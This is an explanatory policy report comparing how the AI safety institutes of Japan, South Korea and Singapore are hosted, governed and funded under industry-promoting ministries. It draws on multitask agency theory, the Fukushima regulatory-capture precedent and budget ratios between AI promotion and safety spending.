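# Industry-promoting ministries as hosts of the AI safety institutes in Japan, South Korea and Singapore

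## Who runs the three institutes, and what else do those bodies fund?

An AI safety institute is a public body that studies and tests artificial intelligence (AI) systems for risks. The British government announced the first one in November 2023, and Japan, South Korea and Singapore opened their own in 2024. None of these three can license an AI product or take one off the market. Japan's institute is hosted by a government agency that promotes information technology, South Korea's by an electronics research laboratory, and Singapore's by a university that houses a national research centre. Each host is overseen by a ministry or agency whose main work is to grow a technology industry, so the people who want domestic AI companies to succeed also have a say over the institute that tests AI for risks.

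The idea of a government AI safety institute came out of the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. According to *Future Activities of the AI Safety Institute* (2024), which Japan's Cabinet Office wrote three months later, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a permanent institute there to replace the Frontier AI Taskforce, a temporary unit directly under him. The institute would evaluate advanced systems for the government, free of commercial pressure, and concentrate on systems with both civilian and military uses, effects on society, security, and behaviour that people can neither foresee nor control. The United States put its institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a laboratory of the Department of Commerce, so the Asian governments had a precedent of sorts for an institute under a business ministry.

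Britain, the United States and Japan then agreed to develop testing frameworks together and to exchange information and staff, according to Yoo, Noh and colleagues at South Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute. South Korea made its own plan official at the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024.

### Japan: one agency's offices, twelve ministries' institute

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced the plan for the Japan AI Safety Institute in December 2023, according to the institute's *AI Safety Institute (AISI)*. The institute opened on 14 February 2024. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which runs Japan's industrial policy, announced the opening jointly with the Cabinet Office and the host agency in *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024).

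That host is IPA, which was called the Information-technology Promotion Agency for most of its existence. It changed its English name to Innovation Platform Agency, saying that promoting information technology no longer describes what it does. It now works on AI, data, cybersecurity, training, rule design and "strategic technology support", and has a role in the state's financing of the chipmaker Rapidus.

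METI and the Digital Agency share jurisdiction over IPA, which in turn oversees the institute's secretariat. A second line of authority starts in the Cabinet Office. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026), 12 ministries and agencies take part, along with five related organisations: IPA itself, the research institute RIKEN, and three national institutes for industrial technology, communications and informatics. The health, agriculture and land ministries joined after February 2024. A council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy on AI safety, and a steering committee chaired by the institute's director handles the institute's own projects.

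The rules in the Cabinet Office's founding paper spread control of the institute well beyond METI. The paper planned two or three council meetings a year and a monthly committee meeting, with section chiefs from the ministries among the members. The institute had to consult the ministries on its position before dealing with foreign counterparts, and share the results promptly afterwards.

METI cannot set the institute's policy alone, but IPA, an agency under METI, houses the secretariat that carries out the day-to-day work. All five of the secretariat's original teams sat in IPA's Digital Infrastructure Center, whose head, Kenji Hiramoto, was also the institute's secretary general. Suguru Nishimura has since replaced Hiramoto as secretary general, though Hiramoto remains a deputy director. The director, Akiko Murakami, is a former IBM researcher who is also group chief data officer at the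 insurer Sompo Holdings.

The institute was founded by the joint announcement of February 2024, not by statute. The announcement listed "provisional" tasks, which were research on standards for safety evaluation, work on evaluation methods, and cooperation with foreign institutes. The government's Integrated Innovation Strategy of 2024, a policy document that the cabinet can rewrite, then named it the central institution for AI safety in Japan. Parliament passed an AI law in 2025, but the bill, the Cabinet Office's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of AI-related Technology*, has no chapter on the institute. Its chapters cover general principles, basic measures, a national AI plan and a strategy headquarters. In principle, the ministries could move the institute out of IPA, or close it, without asking parliament.

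In *AI Regulation: Trends in Europe and America and the Situation in Japan*, a July 2024 seminar presentation, institute staff member Hiramoto (2024) noted on the title slide that the institute is not a department in charge of regulation and was offering only general information. According to the early slides, it also "is not an R&D organization". Its work consists of surveys, guides, evaluation methods and coordination, and companies can choose whether to use the results.

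### South Korea: a unit of a state laboratory, with an article of law

In South Korea the chain is shorter and includes one ministry, the Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communications technology), or MSIT, which is responsible for research policy and the digital industries. Its minister at the time, Lee Jong-ho, announced in May 2024 that the institute would open at the government-funded Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI). Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024) quotes Lee on both the "innovation" coming from big technology companies and the anxiety over its risks.

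Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* reports that by October the ministry had visited institutes abroad and settled on three divisions, for policy, evaluation and technology, with offices in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. MSIT presented this plan at the same committee meeting that approved a three-year programme for the cloud computing industry. The institute opened on 27 November 2024. Shortly before its second anniversary, its head, Kim Myuhng-joo, gave an interview to Kim Dong-won (2026), published in *AI Risks Are Only Beginning*.

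Within ETRI, the institute is one unit among many. ETRI's *Organization* lists it alongside laboratories for AI computing and "AI creative research" and a department for aerospace semiconductors. In September 2026, ETRI's president, Park Se-woong, told reporters that it would stop depending on research that ministries commission and turn to national missions, with AI and digital transformation at the centre (Song Yun-seop (2026), *A Great Shift to an AI-Based, National-Mission Research Institute*). Two months later, ETRI had a new list of six main roles. The first is a development role, to build core AI technology that everyone can trust and use (Kim Young-jun (2026), *ETRI Redefines Its Roles Around AI and Next-Generation Communications*).

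The president heads the National AI Strategy Committee, which sits above MSIT. The committee and the ministry jointly issued the *Republic of Korea AI Action Plan* (2026), which aims to make the country one of the world's three leading AI powers. The plan's twelve strategic fields include AI models, culture, defence and an "AI highway" of computing infrastructure, but none has "safety" in its title.

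South Korea's institute is the only one of the three with a place in a statute. The National Assembly passed the law, usually called the AI Basic Act, on 26 December 2024, a month after the institute had opened. It took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 12 puts the institute under MSIT and gives it three jobs, which ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) lists as analysing risks, developing standards and technologies for safety evaluation, and cooperating with other countries. (ITIF, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is an American think tank that is wary of most AI regulation.)

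Article 12, on the AI safety institute, is the last article in the Act's chapter on governance, according to the table of contents that KLRI (2026), South Korea's legislation research institute, gives for the Act as amended in January 2026. The next chapter, Articles 13 to 26, covers developing AI technology and fostering the AI industry, including training data, start-ups, expansion abroad and data centres. Lee (2026) reports in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* that lawmakers say 80 to 90 per cent of the Act promotes the industry and the rest restricts it.

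The Act also gives the ministry, MSIT, enforcement powers. According to *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, published by the Future of Privacy Forum, MSIT may investigate a company that it suspects of breaking certain duties, enter its premises, demand data and order it to stop. Fines reach 30 million won (about 21,000 dollars), though the government has suspended them for at least the first year. Companies that operate AI systems above a set threshold of computing power must assess and reduce the risks and send the results to MSIT. The institute may well help the ministry read those reports, but it has no power to demand them.

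South Korea's institute also lacks a clear mandate to test products already in use. ITIF wants the National Assembly to amend Article 12 so that the institute can evaluate AI systems after their release, monitor failures and publish its findings, which suggests that the law did not already provide for this. ITIF was writing before the amendment of January 2026, so the details of the article may have changed since.

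The institute needs foreign companies' consent to access their models. In June 2026 it signed a memorandum with OpenAI on the safety of advanced AI at ETRI's Seoul office. Park Jong-jin (2026), in *OpenAI Strengthens Cooperation With Korea on Safety*, described the memorandum as an extension of one that MSIT had signed with OpenAI the previous October.

### Singapore: a university centre and its funder

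On 22 May 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) designated an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), as the country's AI safety institute. The university confirmed this the same day in *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). IMDA is a statutory board, a government agency with its own legal identity, under the Ministry of Digital Development and Information. It both develops and regulates the information technology and media industries.

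The centre was two years old by then, having opened in June 2022 with money from IMDA and the National Research Foundation, a government research funder. According to IMDA's *About Trust Technologies*, it works on "trust technologies", such as methods that let companies share data without exposing private information, and on ways to check whether an AI system is trustworthy. It also has to help academics and businesses turn research into products, run a test environment for companies and train 100 specialists. It took on AI safety work in addition to these duties.

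The Singapore AI Safety Institute consists of two bodies, according to its *About Us*. The Digital Trust Centre is the designated institute and does the technical work. IMDA is the "overall government agency", which develops baseline policy, represents the institute abroad and partners with the centre on technical work. The promoting agency is therefore a working part of the institute, whereas in Japan and South Korea a host body stands between the promoting ministry and the institute. The university provides the Singapore institute's premises.

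The institute's only legal basis is its designation. Often working with foreign institutes, it tests how models behave in different languages and how AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) handle sensitive data. It also studies effects on society, such as emotional dependence on chatbots. IMDA calls the institute's findings "science-based input" for its governance work. In describing the arrangement, neither body mentions any power to inspect a company, demand a model or order a change.

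### Who pays for chips, and who pays for AI

The ministry behind Japan's safety institute also hands out the country's subsidies for both AI and computer chips. The same is only partly true of South Korea, and there is little evidence for it in Singapore, although the claim is commonly made about all three countries.

| Promoting ministry | Support for AI | Support for chips | Other main source of chip support |
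|---|---|---|---|
| METI (Japan) | Computing power for companies that train AI models | Subsidies for chipmakers, including Rapidus | None of comparable size |
| MSIT (South Korea) | Graphics processors, AI research, data and infrastructure | Research on domestic AI chips and their use in data centres | The industry ministry |
| IMDA (Singapore) | Programmes that help businesses adopt AI; research on trust technologies | None in its description of its own work | The Economic Development Board |

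Japan treats chips and AI models as parts of one industrial policy and gives both to the same ministry, METI. METI's Commerce and Information Policy Bureau, which announced the safety institute, is also in charge of the semiconductor industry.

MSIT has a very large AI budget. *Safety Budget Trails Performance and Infrastructure by a Factor of 224* (Park Jong-jin, 2026) reports that the government plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027, a figure that a member of the National Assembly obtained from the ministry. An earlier purchase of 13,000 graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, cost about 1.46 trillion won. MSIT divided them among three cloud companies, Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao, according to the OECD's entry for South Korea's *AI Safety Institute*. The ministry for small businesses runs a separate scheme with 264 processors.

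The evidence that South Korea subsidises chipmakers, as distinct from buying chips for AI developers, is mixed. MSIT does support chip development. Its October 2024 cloud plan included the K-Cloud project, which develops domestic AI semiconductors and puts them into data centres. Edaily reports that the Institute of Information & Communications Technology Planning & Evaluation, which distributes the ministry's research grants, also includes AI semiconductors in its plans for 2026. Lee also cites an MSIT plan worth 8.6 trillion won for research on "national strategic technologies", but that total covers many fields and cannot be counted as chip funding.

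The industry ministry has its own budget for the manufacturing side. In 2026 it is putting 1.29 trillion won into research on materials and components, up 9.6 per cent on the year before, according to a policy digest by the law firm Shin & Kim (2026). The digest gives no share for semiconductors, so this figure does not show how the two ministries divide the field. However, MSIT pays for research into AI chips, while the industry ministry is mainly responsible for supporting chip manufacturing, so crediting all of South Korea's chip subsidies to MSIT overstates its stake.

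IMDA's programmes, by contrast, include Spark GenAI, which it launched with the bank DBS and the agency EnterpriseSG, and a "sandbox" in which businesses can try out generative AI. IMDA describes its work as covering digital technology, media, talent and digital infrastructure, and does not mention chip manufacturing. The Economic Development Board, which brings foreign investors to Singapore, handles incentives for chip factories and belongs to a different ministry, the Ministry of Trade and Industry. IMDA has no chip factories of its own to protect, though it may still want Singapore's AI companies to do well.

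## Why might it matter that a promoting ministry is the host?

A ministry that promotes an industry can usually show what its spending achieved, such as the number of graphics processors it installed, companies that adopted AI and models that domestic developers released. A safety institute has less to show, because it succeeds when harm doesn't happen. Economists have a theory that people with several tasks may neglect the ones that others can't measure, and legal scholars and political scientists have applied it to government agencies. The theory implies that a promoting ministry may neglect safety even if its officials are honest and no company lobbies them.

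### Effort goes where results can be counted

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who hires one person to do several tasks. The worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, t = (t₁, …, tₙ), at a private cost C(t). The employer gets the benefit B(t) but sees only signals of the effort, x = μ(t) + e, where μ(t) depends on the effort and e is random error. The employer pays a wage w = αᵀx + β, where each entry of α is the reward for one measured result and β is a fixed sum.

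The worker dislikes risk, so noisy measurement is costly. If r stands for the worker's aversion to risk and Σ for the variances and covariances of the errors, the best contract maximises

B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

on the condition that the worker will always choose the effort that pays best under the contract. The last term grows with the errors, so the employer should attach only a weak reward to a result that it measures badly.

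Holmstrom and Milgrom then considered a worker for whom an hour spent on one task is as burdensome as an hour spent on another. The worker puts each extra hour into the task that pays more. If the employer rewards one task and cannot measure the other, the worker neglects the unmeasured task. Their example was a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill basic skills and stop encouraging curiosity and good writing, which the tests did not measure.

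One remedy in the model is to pay a fixed wage with no bonuses. Another is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that the two kinds of task don't compete for the same person's time. Applied to government, the second remedy is an argument for keeping promotion and safety in separate bodies.

Civil servants seldom earn a bonus for each result, so the model does not carry over directly. In *Too Many Things to Do*, the law professor Biber (2009) argued that agencies face similar but cruder incentives. Legislators can raise or cut an agency's budget, change its jurisdiction or summon its head to an unpleasant hearing, and they base these decisions on what they can see. Biber concluded that an agency will do too little on a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with an easily measured one. The US Forest Service, for example, has to provide timber and protect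 wildlife, and some observers have accused it of putting timber first. According to Biber, this happens even without regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

It is not obvious that safety and promotion conflict, since some safety work helps to sell AI. A working group that AISI Japan runs with industry lists the smooth adoption of AI among the purposes of safety evaluation. A test that reassures hospitals about a diagnostic tool serves both goals. The goals conflict when a finding would delay a product or embarrass the ministry that funded the work, and the theory applies mainly to such findings.

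The measurement problem may also shrink over time. Biber thought that habit and the professional outlook of their staff would often keep agencies from inventing better ways to measure the neglected goal, but developing such measurements is a large part of an AI safety institute's job. If it succeeds, its host will find safety results easier to see and to take credit for.

### A small example with a budget

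Suppose a ministry has a budget B and spends p on promotion and s on safety, so that p + s = B. It values the result at a·ln(p) + b·ln(s), where a and b are the weights it gives to the two goals. The logarithms mean that each extra yen or won adds less than the one before. The ministry does best when the last unit of money is worth the same in both uses, that is, when a/p = b/s. It follows that safety gets the share

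s/B = b/(a + b).

With a = 9 and b = 1, safety gets 10 per cent of the budget. Suppose that safety results count for only half as much because ministers and legislators cannot easily see them. The effective weight b then falls to 0.5, and safety's share falls to 0.5/9.5, or about 5 per cent, even though nobody in the ministry cares any less about safety.

If a finance ministry or cabinet set both budgets using the same formula and the same weights of 9 and 1, safety would get the same share whoever hosted the institute. The host affects safety funding only if its priorities, or its view of the results, differ from those of whoever would set the budgets instead.

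Applying the formula in reverse to a ministry's actual budget does not reveal its priorities, because computing power costs far more than evaluators. In the logarithmic formula, a change in prices leaves the shares of money unchanged, but real programmes involve large, indivisible purchases. Suppose a ministry thinks a national computing cluster and a team of 50 evaluators equally important, and buys both in full. If the cluster costs 1.46 trillion won, as South Korea's graphics processors did, and each evaluator costs an assumed 200 million won a year with overheads, the team costs 10 billion won. Safety then gets 0.7 per cent of the total, although the ministry cares about both equally.

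### How American agencies with mixed duties performed

*Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2012) tested the theory on 144 US federal agencies. Between 2002 and 2008, the White House's budget office graded government programmes, in part on whether they achieved their goals. Carrigan combined the grades for achieving goals from 1,062 programmes into one score per agency, weighted by programme funding. The study then compared agencies that mix regulation with other work against the rest.

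| Type of agency | Number of agencies | Average score for results (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulation and other work | 38 | 47.9 |

The mixed agencies scored 9 points below all the others taken together, a statistically significant gap. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan controlled for each agency's funding and political leaning, and about the same in a second test controlling for funding and parent department.

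The details fit the theory less well. The mixed agencies did about equally badly on their regulatory programmes (49.0) and their other ones (48.2), but they should have done worse on the regulatory ones if promotion crowded out regulation. Confusion over goals might be a better explanation. In staff surveys, 29 per cent of employees at mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, against about 32 per cent at the other two types. The difference is small but in the expected direction.

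Carrigan also checked whether combining functions is harmful in general. Agencies that mixed research with other work scored no lower, and those that mixed grants with other work did not score significantly lower. Apart from agencies that combined regulation with other work, only those that combined services delivered directly by federal employees with other work scored clearly lower. The AI safety institutes study and test but do not regulate, so they resemble the research agencies more than the regulators, and the 9-point gap may not apply to them.

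The grades have weaknesses. Conservative-leaning agencies scored better under the George W. Bush administration, which ran the scheme. Agencies also helped set the goals they were graded against, so a safety programme with unambitious goals could score well.

In the second half of the study, Carrigan examined the Minerals Management Service, which leased offshore oil fields, collected the revenue and regulated the drilling. The government broke it up after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Carrigan concluded that a single agency can still be better than two when the tasks need close coordination, and that political and public demand can shape an agency's priorities as much as its structure does. In a later book, Carrigan (2017) challenged the common view that competing missions explain the failures of regulators, including those overseeing the Fukushima plant.

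### METI's nuclear safety agency

METI has hosted a safety body before. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) opened in 2001 as part of the ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. The Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate body in the Cabinet Office, set safety policy and oversaw NISA, according to World Nuclear News' *New Japanese regulator takes over*.

The main account of what went wrong is *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (NAIIC, 2012). Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up the commission, which interviewed 1,167 people and had the power to demand documents.

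In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission tightened its guidelines on earthquakes, and NISA told operators to check their plants against them. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, was supposed to finish by June 2009 but moved its own deadline to January 2016. NISA knew that the plant needed reinforcing but did not make TEPCO do it, and at the time of the accident TEPCO had reinforced nothing at the three oldest reactors.

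NISA and TEPCO had also known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity, but NISA gave no specific order to prepare for this. It had told operators that they did not need to plan for a complete loss of power, and then asked them to write the justification. NAIIC obtained the evidence for this only by using its legal power, after NISA had failed to answer several requests.

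The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut the power at Fukushima Daiichi. Three reactor cores were badly damaged, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The commission called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It described the relationship as a typical case of regulatory capture.

NISA's place inside METI was only part of NAIIC's explanation for the capture. NAIIC blamed the regulators' lack of expertise and lobbying by the Federation of Electric Power Companies, and wrote that the link with METI was "further exacerbating the problem". The Nuclear Safety Commission's record also suggests that the host was not decisive. The commission sat outside METI, yet in 1991 one of its panels left the details of severe-accident measures to the operators. From 2006 the commission was slow to adopt new international standards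 for emergency planning, partly because it feared alarming residents who had so often heard that nuclear power was safe.

The government moved to separate promotion from regulation before the Diet's commission even existed. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *FY2012 Annual Report* gives the dates:

- On 15 August 2011 the government adopted a basic policy for reforming nuclear regulation.
- On 31 January 2012 the cabinet approved a bill for a new regulator under the Ministry of the Environment. The government wanted the new system to start that April, according to a planning paper published by the Nuclear Regulation Authority.
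- The government later withdrew the bill. Members of the Diet put forward their own, for a commission that no minister could direct, and the Diet passed it on 20 June 2012.
- On 19 September 2012 the Prime Minister appointed the chairman and four commissioners, and the new Nuclear Regulation Authority opened.

By the following March the authority's secretariat had 473 staff. Its budget for the 2012 financial year was 37.8 billion yen.

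The new regulator formally belongs to the Ministry of the Environment, but its independence comes mostly from other rules, which moving NISA's staff to another ministry would not have created. Under the founding Act (Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2012), the Prime Minister needs the consent of both houses of the Diet to appoint a commissioner and can dismiss one only on grounds set out in the Act. Employees of nuclear companies cannot serve as commissioners, and the authority must report to the Diet every year. NAIIC wanted the regulator to go further by publishing minutes of its meetings with bodies that promote nuclear power and adopting a strict "no-return rule", which stops officials from going back to the ministries that promote the industry.

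The United States had made a similar separation in 1974, five years before the accident at Three Mile Island. Its Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics had complained for years that its safety programmes were too weak. Congress gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and development to a separate agency. Carrigan noted that Japan's reform after Fukushima closely resembled this one.

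No Japanese critic appears to have applied the nuclear precedent to Japan's AI safety institute in print, and it is unclear whether anyone has done so in English or Korean for any of the three institutes. One weakness of the comparison is that NISA could order a company to reinforce a reactor, whereas the institutes have no such powers. MSIT and IMDA are closer to the old METI, because each regulates as well as promotes.

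### The case for a shared host

Sharing a host with industrial policy also has advantages. The people who can test an advanced AI system are often those who could build one, and a new body would have to compete for them. ETRI and NTU already employ such researchers. When the Japanese institute opened, METI offered it the knowledge and the domestic and international networks that the ministry had built through IPA and the national institute for industrial technology. The Fukushima findings partly support this argument. NAIIC named a lack of expertise as a cause of capture, so an independent institute with too few engineers could end up relying on the companies it is supposed to test.

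The institutes also need companies to cooperate, and a ministry that already works with developers can make introductions. AISI Japan's working group has subgroups on healthcare, robotics, data quality and conformity assessment, which would be harder to fill from a ministry with no ties to business. Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* recounts a similar argument from the US after the financial crisis, when supporters of the Federal Reserve said that supervising banks gave it data it needed to set monetary policy.

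An institute that depends on developers' goodwill for access may not get the next model if it publishes harsh findings. An institute under the justice or health ministry would face the same risk if it had no legal power to demand access, so changing the host would not solve the problem.

An institute inside a promoting ministry may also have more influence on policy, because its staff can talk to the officials who write subsidy conditions. Those officials could require safety tests from any company that takes public money. An institute outside the ministry would be what Biber calls an "agency as lobbyist", which can comment on another agency's decisions but cannot block them. Biber also warned that splitting an agency is often impractical when its goals are closely connected. Leaving the promoting ministry would not make an institute independent of politicians. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan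 and Poole, 2015) treats a regulator's relationship with its political overseers as a separate design choice.

Finally, companies have less reason to capture an institute without regulatory power. TEPCO resisted new rules because they could interrupt its reactors' operation and weaken its position in lawsuits. A company can ignore a voluntary guide, so it has little reason to spend money on weakening one. This is a good reason to expect less lobbying than in the nuclear case, but a weaker answer to Biber, whose argument does not depend on lobbying. Hiramoto described the Japanese institute as a hub that gathers information and connects companies with each other. Such a hub could become ineffective by avoiding unwelcome questions, even if no one had captured it. The argument that there is less reason for capture would also weaken if a government later made the institute's tests compulsory.

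### Three predictions

If the host ministry matters as the theory suggests, its influence should be visible in the institutes' funding, stated purposes and independence.

A promoting ministry would probably give safety a smaller share of its AI spending than a host with no industry to promote, and safety funding would probably lag when that spending grows. Because computing power is so expensive, a small share means little unless it is compared with the share at institutes that have a different kind of host. The effect would probably be stronger in Japan and South Korea, whose ministries pay for large amounts of computing power, than in Singapore, where another agency handles chip subsidies.

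**Stated purpose.** If the host matters, the institutes should increasingly present safety as a way to spread AI or make domestic companies competitive, and say less about harms that do not affect sales. Officials in the promoting ministries already link safety to competitiveness. Tsuruoka, of METI's AI industry strategy office, gave a talk titled *Securing the Competitiveness of Japan's AI Industry, and AI Safety* at an AI safety symposium in October 2025. It began with Japan's "digital deficit", which was 6.7 trillion yen in 2024 because the country paid that much more abroad for digital services than it earned from them. The prediction, however, is about the institutes' own statements, not the ministry's. It would fail if institutes under other kinds of host used the same words, or if all the institutes had copied the words from a national AI strategy.

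**Independence.** One prediction is that an institute will be reluctant to test models that its own ministry has supported, or to publish bad results about them, and more willing to criticise foreign ones. Japan and South Korea are again the clearest cases. METI's programme to support developers of generative AI started in February 2024, the same month as the safety institute, and MSIT distributes graphics processors that it bought with public money. In Singapore, IMDA is part of the institute, so IMDA officials could influence the work directly. A critical report on a government-backed model would be good evidence against the prediction. A lack of critical reports would be harder to interpret, because the institute might be short of staff or the developer might have refused to hand over the model.

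## How much money and staff do the institutes get, and by what route?

Japan's institute received 8.8 billion yen (more than 80 billion won) in its most recent supplementary budget, about nine times the 8.9 billion won that South Korea's has for 2026. In Singapore, a single grant pays for all the work of the centre that serves as the institute, and the centre gives no separate figure for AI safety.

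In Japan and South Korea, these sums are very small compared with what the same ministries spend on building AI. The ratio depends on what counts as safety spending, and legislators and officials often count different things when they quote one.

### Japan: money that arrives through METI

METI funds IPA through a yearly operating grant. The institute's secretariat is part of IPA, so the institute's regular funding also comes through this grant. The grant is a block sum, and neither the government's AI budget table nor the Cabinet Office's review of the institute shows how much of it goes to the institute. The published figures come from supplementary budgets, which the Diet passes in addition to the regular annual budget.

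The Cabinet Office's *Direction for Strengthening AISI's Functions* (2026), a draft for a meeting of officials on 7 April, lists 380 million yen for the institute from the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget and a staff of 31. Some of the staff also hold posts at IPA or RIKEN, so the institute has less than 31 people's full working time, but the draft does not give the number of full-time staff. The 380 million yen excludes any share of the operating grant, so it is probably less than the institute spent in a year. The Cabinet Office nevertheless used it to compare Japan with Britain, whose institute started with £100 million.

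The government then set aside 8.8 billion yen in the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget to strengthen the institute, 23 times the earlier sum. The institute is to use the money to develop ways of testing AI output in Japanese, and guidelines and checking tools for AI agents. It will also prepare a test bed for examining advanced models before release, and commission the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) to study the safety of robots that work alongside people, so some of the money will pass through the institute to other organisations. The draft does not divide the total between the four uses or specify how much can pay for the institute's own staff.

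Part of the new work belongs to BRIDGE, a Cabinet Office programme that moves research into practical use. METI wrote the plan for the institute's project in January 2026, and the plan, which the Cabinet Office published, shows the route of the money:

1. The Cabinet Office transfers it to METI.
2. METI pays it to IPA, for the institute, as an operating grant.
3. The institute hires companies to carry out surveys, build tools and prepare test data.

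So METI handles even the money that starts in the Cabinet Office. It may not be able to redirect that money, because the plan fixes what the institute must deliver by March 2027: a guide and a testing tool for AI agents, three sets of training and test data, an evaluation program and a scheme for certifying AI systems. But METI wrote those terms, and justified them partly on the grounds that they should attract private investment in AI. The plan doesn't give the project's budget. The money comes from the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget, so it is probably part of the 8.8 billion yen, and adding it to that figure would risk counting it twice.

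Supplementary funding is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff because it may not be renewed the next year. In December 2025, a committee of the governing Liberal Democratic Party asked for stable operating grants from both the Cabinet Office and METI. The Cabinet Office agreed in its April draft that the government needed to look into this.

In the meantime, the government is lending the institute civil servants. In February 2026 the Cabinet Office began asking ministries for staff, and by April it was arranging 13 secondments of one or two years each. Five secondees would write safety guidelines for fields such as healthcare and finance, and work on data quality and certification. Three would work on security, three on running the organisation, one on relations with foreign institutes and one on a survey of how people use AI. The institute was also recruiting engineers, mainly researchers,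 but the secondments would add more administrators and policy staff than model testers.

In the April draft, the Cabinet Office judged that the safety institute lacks the resources and staff to build its own testing tools or carry out evaluations itself. The National Institute of Informatics made a data set for improving the safety of Japanese language models, which Japan supplied to other countries in the safety institute's name. The electronics company NEC and others built a tool that automatically checks for harmful output, and the safety institute published that under its own name too. The safety institute does not look for backdoors (hidden weaknesses that someone has planted in a model) or test whether a model could steer people's political views. The Cabinet Office attributed these gaps to a lack of people and money, and concluded that the institute had ended up producing only guides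 for companies.

That last judgement is a little harsh, because the draft records that the institute led a track of joint testing with foreign institutes. The draft also describes the institute before most of the 8.8 billion yen could have been spent. But the Cabinet Office coordinates the institute's policy and had little to gain from making it look weak, except perhaps a stronger case for more money.

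### What Japan spends on building AI

The Cabinet Office's *AI-Related Budget for Fiscal 2026* divides 502.7 billion yen between the four aims of the national AI plan.

| Aim | Billion yen | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI | 455.9 | 90.7% |
| Using AI | 43.8 | 8.7% |
| Adapting work and society to AI | 1.9 | 0.4% |
| Making AI trustworthy | 1.1 | 0.2% |

One METI project receives 387.3 billion yen, 77 per cent of the whole budget, for a domestic AI model that can handle several kinds of data and control robots. According to *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project* (2026), a Jiji Press report in Tuoi Tre News, Noetra, a company founded by SoftBank and other firms, leads the project with engineers from SoftBank and the start-up Preferred Networks. The project will run for five years, and METI plans to give it more money after the first year. AIST, which the safety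 institute will pay to study robot safety, is also helping Noetra work with research institutions.

Without this project, the 2026 budget would be 115.4 billion yen, down from 196.9 billion yen the year before. The apparent boom in Japanese AI spending, at least in the regular budget, therefore comes from one ministry's decision to fund a single model.

Of the 1.1 billion yen for trustworthy AI, the table lists about 800 million yen from the education ministry for research into making generative models more transparent and reliable, and about 100 million yen for the Cabinet Office to carry out studies under the AI law. Neither item comes from METI, and the table does not mention the institute, so the 1.1 billion yen is not the institute's budget. The table leaves out programmes whose AI spending the government could not separate from the rest, and these may include money inside IPA's block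 grant.

Dividing the money for building AI by the money for trustworthy AI gives

455.9 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 414.

The 1.1 billion is rounded, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 400 to 430. The ratio describes the regular budget fairly, but the institute's 8.8 billion yen is in a different budget, so it is a poor measure of what Japan spends on AI safety.

Work on securing AI agents probably moved from the fiscal 2026 bids into the supplementary budget. When the ministries submitted those bids, the Cabinet Office listed 3.6 billion yen for ensuring that AI is used appropriately. The bids included a new item for the institute and other bodies to help make AI agents secure. The final table has 1.1 billion yen under its closest heading, but the government had changed its categories in between, so the two figures are not directly comparable. METI's BRIDGE plan describes very similar work on agents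 and says that the government is bringing the institute's expansion forward.

METI, by contrast, requested money for investment in AI and chips without specifying an amount. Together, the ministries requested 188.9 billion yen plus several such unspecified amounts, and the final budget was more than two and a half times that figure.

A fairer comparison would include supplementary money on both sides. In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said the government's latest economic package contained more than 400 billion yen for AI. The institute's 8.8 billion yen is at most 2.2 per cent of that, which is still small but about ten times trustworthy AI's share of the regular budget.

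### South Korea: the October audit

Every autumn, committees of South Korea's National Assembly audit the government by questioning ministers and agencies. At the audit of MSIT on 6 October 2026, Lee Ju-hee of the governing Democratic Party compared two parts of the ministry's draft AI budget for 2027. Lee's figures came from the ministry, and Park Jong-jin reported them the same day.

The ministry planned to spend 6.149 trillion won, or 65.2 per cent of its AI budget, on performance and infrastructure, which covers model development, computing power and data. It planned to spend 27.4 billion won, or 0.3 per cent, on safety and trust, which covers safety testing and verification, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), action against deepfakes, and assessments of ethics and social impact. About a third of the budget was for programmes in neither category.

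In billions of won, the ratio for 2027 is

6,149 ÷ 27.4 ≈ 224.

Park also gives the growth from 2026, which was 116 per cent for performance and infrastructure and 36 per cent for safety and trust. Working backwards from these rates, the ratio for 2026 was

(6,149 ÷ 2.16) ÷ (27.4 ÷ 1.36) ≈ 2,847 ÷ 20.1 ≈ 141.

The ministry classified no spending as safety in 2023. The ratio was 36 to 1 in 2024 and had almost quadrupled to 141 to 1 by 2026, before anyone drafted the budget that Lee criticised. Safety spending grew in 2027, but to hold the ratio at its 2026 level the ministry would have had to budget 43.5 billion won for safety, 16 billion more than it did. The extra 16 billion is about 0.4 per cent of what it plans to spend on graphics processors.

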